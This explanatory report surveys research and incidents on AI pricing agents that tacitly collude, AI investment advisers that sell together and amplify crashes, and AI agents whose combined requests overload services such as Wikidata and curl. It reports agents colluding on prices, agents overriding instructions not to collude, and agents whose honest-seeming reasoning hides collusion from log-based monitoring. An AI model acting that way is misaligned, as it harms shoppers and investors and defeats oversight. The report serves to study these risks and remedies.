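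Bichler and colleagues note that the simulated market leaves out stock levels, differences between customers, the effort of searching for a better price and sellers with many products. Costs and demand also never change, which makes a rival's price cut easy to recognise. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiment, two identical agents took an average of 195 rounds to meet the test for a settled price, which requires 100 steady rounds. That is over six months for a shop that changes prices daily, and its costs could change in that time, but it is less than a day and a half for software that reprices every ten minutes.

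### When the agents differ

Rival shops won't usually run identical agents. This might protect customers, since it is harder for an agent to predict a rival that works differently. Keppo and colleagues tested this using agents built on a freely available DeepSeek model, running each arrangement ten times.

Two identical agents that valued future profits settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one of them valued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had no access to the other's past prices. These prices correspond to collusion scores of about 0.91, 0.49 and 0.36. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning seller, prices never settled and ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. A larger and a smaller version of the model still settled 21% above it, with the smaller one following the larger one.

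A check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini complicates this. Two identical agents settled at $2.31, far above the monopoly price. Making one of them short-sighted lowered the price to $2.00, and hiding the rival's past prices from one of them lowered it to $2.09. The lower prices helped customers, but they also helped the sellers, because the identical agents had priced so high that they reduced their own profits. If both sellers charged these average prices, the collusion score would be about 0.14 for the identical agents, and 0.96 and 0.83 for the mixed pairs. There were only five runs of each setup, but the mixed pairs' prices were still 36% and 42% above the competitive level, which hardly suggests that collusion had broken down.

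The paper also reports that prices with three, four and five sellers were 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, but it measures all of them against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, to about $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Measured against those prices, four sellers charged about 23% more, and even the lowest of the five sellers' prices was about 15% higher. Competition did increase with the number of sellers, but less than it appears from the published percentages.

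Lee's experiment is the closest test of what happens when pricing agents come from different providers. Four sellers competed in a market, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with reasoning turned down as far as possible. In some arrangements all four sellers used the same model, in others two used one model and two used another, and in one each seller used a different model. Each arrangement had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05.

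| Models in the market | Average price | Collusion score |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 |

The mixed markets scored 0.31 on average and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A market combining two providers had the highest score. Only the market with all four models was clearly more competitive, and even that result is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. In half of that market's runs, the price ended well above the competitive level.

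*Institutional AI* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested pairs of sellers that ran on models from OpenAI, xAI and Google and chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Lee reports that its pairs using models from different providers colluded about as much as its pairs using the same model. Buying from different providers therefore seems to offer little protection against collusion.

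Part of the reason is that each model has its own pricing habits. In Lee's experiment, Gemini agents opened at $3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude agents opened at $2.50 in all 220 of theirs. Both prices are above the monopoly level, so prices start high and fall until the agents stop cutting them. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini agents, prices stayed at $3.00. Each seller in those markets earned less than half of the competitive profit, and the agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

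The agent that keeps prices high gains less than some of its rivals. Gemini tended to settle on the highest price, and its rivals charged a few cents less and took its customers. Of the three models that colluded, DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets and Gemini the least, so an investigator who started with the most profitable seller would be looking at the wrong agent.

Lee's data also suggest that the expectation of a price war, the usual explanation for high prices, may be only part of the reason. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude answered about half of all new undercuts with a cut of their own. After that, they answered only about one in five. In the GPT-4 experiment with the profit-focused instructions, a 10-cent price cut by one agent was associated with a cut of only about 1 cent by the other in the next round. Language models may also keep prices high because they stop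 adjusting them, which a test that looks for actual punishments could miss.

### One model, two outcomes

The same model can behave very differently depending on how a deployer sets it up. Bichler and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two setups, both in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. In one, the agent saw a full list of recent prices, including its rival's, and set a new price every round. In the other, it received only a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds and replied with a set of probabilities, from which a program drew the prices.

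Two agents of the first kind kept prices so high that customers got only 15% of the total gains from trade, compared with 95% when both agents were of the second kind. The researchers then changed one feature of the standard market at a time and ran each version five times. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, removed about half of the price increase.

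This agrees with Keppo and colleagues' result on access to past prices, and it suggests a marketplace could help by giving sellers delayed or aggregated data. But an agent can often look up a rival's price the way a shopper does. Hiding prices also doesn't always work. In one run, an agent that saw only its own sales competed with one that saw everything. The better-informed agent kept returning to a high price. The other learned from its sales that it could charge slightly less, and it took 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest. It resembles what happened to Gemini in Lee's markets, although here each mixture had only one run.

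Shops may adopt these agents even if the agents never lead to collusion. The agent with summarised data undercut four standard learning algorithms and so earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit. The risk of collusion would arise later, when the rivals bought language models too.

A provider that tests its model in one setting can't learn much about whether the model will keep prices high without an agreement, because the deployer chooses what the agent sees and someone else controls the rival agent. Bichler and colleagues want logs to record the whole set-up, including the model version, the instructions, the data the agent received, its notes, the price it recommended and any human override.

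### What brings prices down

Garra compared three remedies using two DeepSeek agents with the profit-focused instructions. Each remedy had seven runs, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The scores are based on prices.

| Remedy | Average price | Price-based score |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 0.57 |
| A warning that someone is monitoring the market | $1.58 | 0.24 |
| A penalty for sustained overcharging | $1.51 | 0.08 |
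| A third seller with random prices | $1.33 | −0.37 |

To apply the penalty, the simulation keeps a running total of each seller's overcharges, multiplies it by a probability of detection that rises with the market price, and subtracts the result from that round's profit. The agents aren't told about the rule, but they see the reduced profits and learn that high prices earn less than before. This is attractive, but the rule requires someone to know the competitive price, which is easy in a simulation and hard in a real market.

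The third seller set prices at random around $1.47, so it was not trying to undercut anyone. It still pushed the other two sellers' prices below the new competitive price of about $1.38. But any new seller takes some customers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of disrupting collusion from the effect of ordinary competition. A regulator also can't add a seller to a market as easily as Garra did.

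Changing the ordinary instructions had a larger effect than the warning. When the instructions mentioned selling more at a lower price, the agents charged $1.40 even with no remedy in place.

Studies disagree about whether telling agents not to collude works. When Keppo and colleagues gave that instruction to pairs of GPT-5-mini agents that valued future profits, the price fell to $1.04, just above cost. In *Institutional AI*, a prohibition in the instructions did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) finds that reasoning models largely override firms' stated intentions. The models and the wording differ between these studies, so an instruction that works for one agent may do nothing for another. Even where the instruction works, a shop left with a profit of 4 cents on each sale would soon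 delete it.

### Why reading the agents' reasoning is not enough

Language models have an apparent advantage over older pricing software because they can write down their reasons. An inspector with full access to the logs could check them for signs of collusion, or for agents whose stated reasons don't match what they do.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether this would work. They ran nine models in the standard market, each against a copy of itself, and had every agent explain its thinking before setting a price. Another model extracted causal claims from these explanations, for example that the rival's price influences the agent's own. Statistical tests on the recorded prices and profits then showed which influences were real. A score from 0 to 1 measures how well the claims match the test results.

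| Model | Collusion score | Match between reasoning and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 |

An agent's honesty about its reasoning did not indicate whether it colluded. GPT-5 described the influences on its prices most accurately and still kept prices well above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama were almost equally accurate, yet Sonnet earned nearly as much as a monopolist and Llama sold at a loss. Across all nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between the honesty and collusion scores. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but an inspector would need a strong one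 to identify collusion this way. Collusion was weaker with three sellers, and honesty again did not predict it.

Lee and Park also checked whether the agents' stated attitude, competitive or cooperative, matched the prices they set. The Claude models wrote that they were cooperating and priced accordingly. An inspector who happened to read those notes could have recognised the problem, but a check for dishonest reasoning would not have flagged them.

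There is also no reliable set of words to search for. In Lee's markets, a form of "collude" or "collusion" appeared in the notes for 34% of DeepSeek's pricing decisions, 21% of Claude's and 0.1% of GPT's. Yet Claude's own markets were far more collusive than DeepSeek's, and GPT's had the highest prices. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price, and the agents called that tacit collusion too. In the GPT-4 experiment, only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, even though planting such a sentence was enough to raise prices. The text has some influence on what an agent does, but how often a word appears is a poor guide to how high the price is.

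Even an honest explanation from a pricing agent may reveal no wrongdoing. An agent might write that its rival has held at $1.70, that matching it has been profitable and that a cut would probably start a price war. All of this may be true, and a careful shopkeeper might reason the same way. It shows no agreement, which competition law generally requires to establish collusion. Whether customers are overpaying depends on costs, demand and what the rival would do if the price changed, and the agent's reasoning doesn't settle these questions. Lee and Park therefore want regulators to rely mainly on market outcomes, for instance by using statistical tests for prices that stay above the competitive level.

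They also suggest showing an agent invented moves by a rival and recording how it responds. A provider could do this with its own model and no one else's data. If the agent refuses to cut its price however far the invented rival undercuts it, or always responds with a cut of its own, the provider has learned something that ordinary logs might never show. But an agent might recognise the test and behave differently. The test also covers only one agent, and Lee's mixed markets show that the price depends on which other agents it meets.

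## AI advisers and traders that sell at the same time

Investment systems can push prices down by reacting to each other, much as pricing agents can keep prices high. Many follow rules to sell when a client's losses or the market's swings get too large. A falling price triggers some of these rules, and the resulting sales lower the price further, which triggers more of them.

Suppose five advisory systems from different providers hold the same share, which trades at $100. Each system has its clients' agreement to halve their holdings if the price falls by a set percentage, and each system's sales lower the price by $2. Bad news then lowers the price to $95.

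| Event | Reason in the seller's log | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | – | $95 |
| System A sells | Price down 5%, limit 5% | $93 |
| System B sells | Price down 7%, limit 7% | $91 |
| System C sells | Price down 9%, limit 9% | $89 |
| System D sells | Price down 11%, limit 11% | $87 |
| System E sells | Price down 13%, limit 13% | $85 |

The news took $5 off the price and the sales took off another $10. Every sale followed a sensible rule that the clients had authorised. The price fell another $8 after A sold, so someone reviewing A's log later would probably approve of the sale. The log wouldn't show that A's sale had set off B's.

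If the limits had been three points apart (5%, 8%, 11% and so on), A's sale would have taken the price to $93, a fall of 7%, and the selling would have stopped there. So the size of the fall depends on how the five limits are spaced, and each provider knows only its own limit.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives a formula for such a spiral when each sale moves the price in proportion to its size:

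total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − κ)

Here κ is the further fall that automatic sales cause for each 1% fall in the price. If κ is 0.5, a 5% fall grows to 10%, and if κ is 0.8, the same 5% fall grows to 25%. If κ is 1 or more, prices keep falling until the sellers run out, as happens in the table.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-known fall of this kind took only minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. US share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

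High-frequency traders, whose computers often buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and then began reselling them, largely to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The futures price fell more than 5% in under five minutes.

The fall spread to individual shares, and many automated traders stopped trading. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% higher or lower than moments earlier, some at a cent a share. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's system paused trading for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover. By about 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier prices.

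The US regulators for shares and futures published their full account on 30 September 2010, nearly five months after the crash. They had to piece it together from the records of many exchanges and trading firms, and it was still incomplete. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

The programs of 2010 were much simpler than today's AI agents, but their logs posed the same problem. The mutual fund company's own records would have shown an authorised order that its program carried out as instructed.

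The crash of October 1987 is a closer precedent for AI advisers that follow similar rules. Kohli notes that investors then had $60–90 billion under portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares by formula as prices fell.

### How a thousand advisers can count as two

A market is steadier when investors disagree, because one person's sale meets another's purchase. The number of advisers says little about how much they disagree. A better guide is the effective number of independent decision-makers, which comes from the same formula that reduced nine language models to about 2.2 independent votes:

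effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of advisers and r is the average correlation between the views of any two.

For 1,000 advisers with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 1,000 ÷ 500.5, or about two. A million advisers would also count as about two, because the result can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

The formula is based on how much the advisers' average view moves. If 1,000 advisers are independent, their individual swings mostly cancel out, and the average moves only about 3% as much as a single adviser's view. If the correlation between advisers is 0.5, the average moves 71% as much, the same as the average of two independent advisers.

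Kohli uses the same formula but builds the correlation from three quantities:

r = (1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)

H is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. Kohli sets it at 0.66, based on worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of use. The letter c is the share of the variation in models' views that is common to all providers, which an earlier study put at about 0.48. Lowercase h is the share of the variation in advice that comes from the client's own circumstances, which Kohli sets at 0.4.

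The correlation is then 0.49, and the effective number is about 2.0. With the market shares of companies that sell models to businesses, where no provider dominates as much, the effective number is 2.7. Even if no two clients shared a provider, it would be only 3.5, because the models' outputs would still be correlated.

These figures depend heavily on h, for which Kohli cites no measurement. If clients' circumstances explained 80% of the variation in advice instead of 40%, the effective number would be about six. People may also choose a different provider for investment advice than for other questions.

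### A simulated market with AI advisers

An effective number of two suggests that the whole market might sell at once. Kohli tested this in a simulation because there are no large-scale data on how AI advisers trade.

The simulated market contains 20 large US companies, with share returns drawn from 33 years of real data. In the main version, clients with AI advisers own 5% of the market. They are more likely to consult their advisers after big price moves. The chance is 10% on a day after no movement and 40% after a move twice the usual size.

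The advisers also check risk every day and make any sales immediately. Half of them cut a client's holdings when the market becomes more volatile, and 30% halve the holdings once the client has lost more than 15% from the peak. Four times as much selling moves prices only twice as much.

Kohli's main measure is how far the AI advisers' own trading pushes the share index down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. This drop was 0.62% at a 1% market share, 1.41% at a 5% share and 2.16% at a 15% share. These numbers are rough, because another set of runs with what seem to be the same settings gave 1.95% instead of 1.41%.

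For comparison, Kohli simulated a traditional robo-adviser, a program that manages portfolios by fixed rules. It had the same views and risk rules as the AI advisers but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, with different clients on different days. The worst losses caused by the AI advisers were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as those caused by the robo-adviser, depending on market share. At the 5% share the ratio was 1.82, with a margin of error of 0.79, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger.

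This comparison is about speed and timing more than AI. An ordinary program that checked every client daily and sold at once should have much the same effect. A company could also run a language model on the slower schedule.

The market's ordinary volatility was 19.5% a year without AI advisers and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only this measure would miss the problem.

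### Why using different models didn't help

Replacing one dominant provider with ten equal ones changed the worst losses by 0.2%, with a margin of error of 5 points. This is consistent with the advisers' views counting as only two, because most of those views concern which shares to own. An adviser that ranks Microsoft above Apple sells Apple and buys Microsoft, which has little effect on the market as a whole. The market falls when advisers cut all their holdings together, and in the simulation they do this because of the risk rules and clients' reactions to big moves.

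The spiral plays only a small part. In one version, Kohli gave every adviser risk rules and made prices respond in full proportion to sales. Even then, the estimated κ reached only 0.06, which would turn a 5% fall into about 5.3%. So the simulated advisers sell together mostly because they respond to the same rise in volatility, not to each other's sales. But the estimate averages over calm and bad days, and κ may be higher in a crisis.

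Kohli also tested which statistics a regulator could use to anticipate large losses. Across 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen settings, provider concentration in the first half of a run predicted essentially nothing about the worst losses in the second half. An index based mainly on the AI advisers' total trading explained 56% of the variation in those losses.

Provider diversity did help when only one provider made a mistake. Kohli gave some advisers falsely pessimistic news for five days. The index fell by up to 105 basis points when the false news went to a provider with 80% of clients, compared with 19 when it went to one of ten equally sized providers. When all the providers received the same false news, the number of providers made almost no difference.

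Kohli also argues that more diverse models would reduce crowding, in which many clients buy or sell the same few shares at the same time. The results support this only weakly. Switching to ten equal providers reduced the measure of crowding by 1% to 5%, which could be due to chance. Making advice more personal reduced it by 10% to 15%.

### Making the rules less alike

Kohli tested several changes, each against the same simulated market.

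| Change | Effect on the worst losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No clear effect |
| Advice that depends more on the client's circumstances | +6% |
| Large random changes to each adviser's views | +12% |
| Spreading each sale over five days | −24% |
| A daily cap on AI advisers' total trading | −35% |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients. The cap takes effect when the advisers' combined trading reaches 20% of a normal day's volume, and then limits it to 10%. This slows the selling without stopping the market. The cap was active on about 15% of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1% when combined with the other two changes. Applying it requires adding up the advisers' trading across competing platforms, which Kohli proposes to do without revealing any client's trades.

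The random changes to opinions about shares did harm because advisers kept trading on them. Clients replaced their portfolios about eleven times a year instead of once, and the costs lowered their returns. Creel suggests adding randomness to each firm's screening in hiring, but in this market randomness helped when it was added to the settings of the risk rules.

The best remedy also depends on the selling rule. When all the advisers sold in response to volatility, varying their settings cut the worst losses by 65% and slower selling cut them by 19%. When they all sold in response to losses, slower selling cut the worst losses by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect. Some clients own more shares than others, so their losses already differ and their loss limits don't all take effect at once.

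A provider could slow down or vary its own system's sales without anyone's help. But a client who sells slowly risks a further fall in the price, and much of the benefit goes to other investors. If only one provider did this, its clients might sell last.

### When AI selling makes a crash worse, and when it doesn't

Kohli also replayed real crashes with AI advisers added to the market. The table shows the results if their clients owned 10% of it.

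| Crash | Fall without AI advisers | Change in the fall (basis points) | Largest temporary effect on prices (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | +253 | −561 |
| 2000–01 | 26.3% | +109 | −351 |
| 2008 | 67.8% | −148 | −604 |
| 2011 | 18.8% | +178 | −343 |
| 2018 | 23.2% | +88 | −312 |
| 2020 | 39.7% | +858 | −939 |
| 2022 | 17.8% | −15 | −213 |

In the 2020 crash, the AI advisers deepened the fall from 39.7% to about 48%. With the three changes in place, they added 2.52 percentage points to the fall instead of 8.58, though the margin of error was 2.63 points.

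The advisers made the 2008 crash slightly less deep. They sold early, which pushed prices down sooner, and bought again as volatility eased, before the market reached its lowest point. The changes for 2018 and 2022 could be due to chance. So AI advisers seem most dangerous in fast crashes, while in slow ones their early selling may do little lasting damage or even make the total fall smaller.

In the replays, the other investors don't change their strategy. Real hedge funds might limit the fall by buying cheap shares, or deepen it by selling ahead of the AI advisers. The simulation also leaves out bonds, currencies and smaller companies. It is therefore better evidence of which crashes to worry about than of how much worse AI would make the next one.

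Some experiments suggest that AI traders could be less prone than people to herding, which means ignoring one's own information to follow others. In 2025 the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models take part in a classic trading experiment, in which each trader receives private information about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied mostly on their own information and herded less than human participants had, which could mean fewer bubbles. However, instructions that steered the models towards maximising profit could lead them to herd when that was the best strategy.

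This result is reassuring about panics that spread by imitation. But each trader in the experiment receives different information, whereas AI advisers may all read the same news and volatility measure. They can then sell at the same time without copying one another.

### Speculators who profit from other people's rules

Other traders can also exploit predictable selling. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Wharton finance professors Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein. They find that well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

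The five advisory systems in the first table are investors of this kind. Suppose two AI speculators correctly value the share at $100. They sell enough to push the price down to $95, and the five systems then follow their rules and sell, which pushes it down to $85. The speculators then buy back more than they sold and wait for the price to recover. If either buys too early, the price stops falling and the plan earns less, so each does better if the other waits.

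Trading programs may be able to collude without an agreement. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网), describes a Wharton simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could gradually come to manipulate prices by responding to each other's moves. This resembles tacit collusion between pricing agents, but it harms other investors instead of shoppers.

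Speculators might find AI advisers easy to exploit. Kohli cites a study in which language models' forecasts extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts. An adviser that expects a falling share to keep falling will tend to sell after a drop, which is what the speculators need. But Kohli's simulated market has no speculators who plan around the advisers' rules, so it doesn't show how much such speculators would add to the losses.

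### What financial firms let AI do now

Most financial firms don't yet let AI trade freely. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is based on a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's news article on the results, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had broadly autonomous ones. At most 9% used agents for tasks such as executing trades or expected to within the next year. The firms reported on themselves, and those that didn't respond may differ.

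凤凰网, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to make trading decisions. It also reports that only 24% of firms in a survey said they deeply understood the AI systems they get from other companies, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. A bank that relies on such assurances may not know whether its risk system reacts to the same signals as a competitor's.

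A survey of firms also misses people who ask a chatbot for advice and then place the order themselves. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions. If many of them were advised to sell on a day when the market was falling, a broker's records would show only that its customers had decided to sell.

Kohli and the Bank of England are therefore mostly describing a future risk. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that the evidence suggested trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She warned that this could change quickly, and that agents responding alike to the same triggers could then amplify volatility in a crisis.

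Jonathan Hall is an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk at that time from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The two statements are compatible because the first is about current use and the second is about what agents could do. In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall had already argued that trading agents could make markets more efficient in good times but also more brittle and highly correlated.

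The Committee takes a similar view, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, but is concerned that widespread use could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if every agent works as intended, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 also describes a recent case of investors selling together. Many hedge funds use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in government bonds. Market intelligence suggests that some of them cut their positions, which contributed to a rise in French bond yields and so a fall in bond prices. The effects on other markets were limited. Crowded selling is already a problem, and AI might change its speed and the number of investors involved.

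Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is now running its own simulations, with a focus on herding that could make sell-offs worse. In one project, Logos, the Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, to put agents based on language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden says the aim is to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Kohli's advisers follow fixed rules, so such an experiment could show whether language models sell together without being given a rule to do so. It could also test safeguards, such as a switch to limit or stop trading across the whole market.

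## Ordinary requests that together overload a shared service

Ordinary requests from several providers' systems can together overload a website or a small group of people, as with the restaurant bookings.

Suppose a library's online catalogue can answer 1,000 requests a minute. To stop any single visitor from overloading it, the library blocks anyone who sends more than 900. One evening, agents from five providers are looking up books for their users. Each provider's agents send 800 requests a minute, so each provider's log shows traffic within the limit. But the catalogue receives 4,000 requests a minute, and most of them fail, including many from people sitting in the library.

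The library could lower the limit to 200, so that five providers together can't exceed its capacity. But a sixth provider could overload it again, and when only one provider's agents are active, they could use only a fifth of the capacity. The safe limit depends on how many heavy users turn up at once, which the library can't know in advance. The library could also cap the total, which would keep the catalogue running but turn away three requests in four.

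The evidence for this kind of failure comes from real services rather than simulations. Its main weakness is that the affected organisations can usually count the requests they receive but often can't tell who sent them.

### An outage at Wikidata

Demand for content from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, has grown significantly since the start of 2024. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports especially strong growth in demand for the foundation's 144 million images, videos and other files. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* (Petrillo and Müller) reports a 50% rise in bandwidth and attributes most of the rise to bots.

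Bots account for 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. People mostly read popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of these in data centres close to its readers. Crawlers, programs that copy a site page by page, also request pages that hardly anyone reads, which the main data centres have to supply.

In May 2026 automated traffic caused a partial outage of the query service for Wikidata, Wikimedia's free database of facts. The engineers' account, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), dates the start to 7 May, when aggressive scrapers (programs that collect data) began sending requests to the service. Many users' queries timed out. The service's limiter also blocked the program that updates its data, so the answers it did return became outdated. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026),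 citing Wikimedia's incident report, says that half of outside queries timed out and six servers were more than 20 hours out of date.

Automatic alerts showed the engineers that the service was in trouble, but not who was responsible. On 8 May they limited the heaviest senders they could find in a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites, but the outage continued over the weekend. On 11 May they searched the query service's own logs and found a scraper that was missing from the sample. After they limited it, timeouts returned to normal. Senders who make few but demanding requests are hard to find in such a sample, because 1,280 slow queries would appear in it only about ten times.

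Wikimedia took nearly five months to publicly connect a provider to the outage. It found that agents operated by OpenAI had made millions of requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries, which may have contributed to the outage (Greig, 2026, in *Wikimedia Foundation*). Wikimedia began that investigation only after reports that AI agents had tried to break into other websites, and it expressed concern about how much effort the work took.

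The outage is imperfect evidence that combined requests can overload a service. Several scrapers were active, but the last one the engineers found may have been enough to cause the overload by itself, and their account doesn't include each sender's share of the load. A provider may not know its own share either. Petrillo and Müller say that big companies don't always see all their traffic, because several teams may be taking the same data.

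### Ten security reports a day

Requests can overload people as well as servers. The software project curl makes a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw to its maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the security team had seven members in September 2025 and received three or four reports a week. He wrote that assessing a report took anything from hours to several days and usually involved several members of the team.

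By May 2026 the team was getting more than one report a day, according to a passage by Stenberg quoted in Willison (2026), *The pressure*. For several days in October it received about 10 a day (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*), roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier. If each report took one person only four hours, 10 a day would keep five people busy full time.

The maintainers noticed the increase by trying to keep up with their inbox. Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that curl has received hundreds of reports in the last few months, all involving AI to some extent. A report's language, length and detail usually reveal that AI was involved, but not which provider's model the reporter used. Each reporter may have sent only one or two reports.

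Some of the reports are duplicates because several people run the same tools. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) lists this problem alongside the volume of reports. Similar models can therefore add to an overload. If ten people's tools find the same flaw, the team has to read ten reports about it.

Curl's maintainers had signed up for a service in which Anthropic scans important free software for security flaws, and on 5 November 2026 it sent them 45 reports in one email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg says it may be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. The project at least has that option because the reports came from one known sender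 rather than hundreds of unconnected reporters.

### Music that hardly anyone plays

In November 2025, the music streaming service Deezer reported that it was receiving over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or about 34% of all uploads (Deezer, 2025). By April 2026, it was receiving almost 75,000 a day, or 44% of uploads, according to TechCentral.ie's *Music streaming platform Deezer sees tidal wave of AI created uploads* (2026).

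Deezer has these figures because its researchers spent two and a half years building a tool to detect AI music. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the tool recognises only songs from certain generators and that people can get around it, so the real number may be higher. The counts combine songs from different generators, so they don't show how much each provider's product contributes.

Listening to two minutes of every AI track would take Deezer's staff 2,500 hours a day, the work of more than 300 people on eight-hour shifts. Deezer copes by using software to check the tracks. AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer flags up to 85% of those streams as fraudulent. Without the checks, much of the harm would probably fall on other musicians, whose songs compete for the same recommendations and royalties.

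### Agents, crawlers and people with AI tools

These loads come from different kinds of sender, and recipients often can't tell which kind sent a given item. At curl, people generally submit reports that AI tools helped them find or write. Stenberg complains about reporters who leave everything to the AI, including the communication, and the team may be unable to tell whether a person or an agent submitted such a report. Deezer's detector has a similar limit, because it recognises how a song was made but not who or what uploaded it.

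Wikimedia's traffic mixes crawlers, agents and its volunteers' editing tools. Petrillo and Müller point out that anyone can pretend to be a particular AI bot. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that a recount of the site's 2025 traffic found a very large number of bots in May and June built to look like human visitors and avoid detection. The OpenAI case is the only one here in which the affected organisation attributed a large unrequested load to a provider's agents.

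The difference matters because a provider can slow down agents that it runs itself. But if a user asks a chatbot to look for flaws in curl and then pastes the answer into the project's reporting form, the provider's log shows one ordinary conversation about code, and the report appears only in curl's records.

### Filtering, limits and charging

Recipients can filter requests, limit them or charge for them, but this may not solve the problem. Deezer has had some success with filtering. It labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, and ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms* adds that Deezer no longer stores high-resolution versions of them and doesn't pay for fraudulent plays. Honest musicians who use AI for whole songs also lose their place in the recommendations, but a listener misses little if the service fails to recommend a good AI song.

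Filtering has been much harder for curl. According to the free-software news site LWN, Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. Many reports then described flaws that AI had invented. That changed around March 2026, with the start of what *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) calls "high quality chaos".

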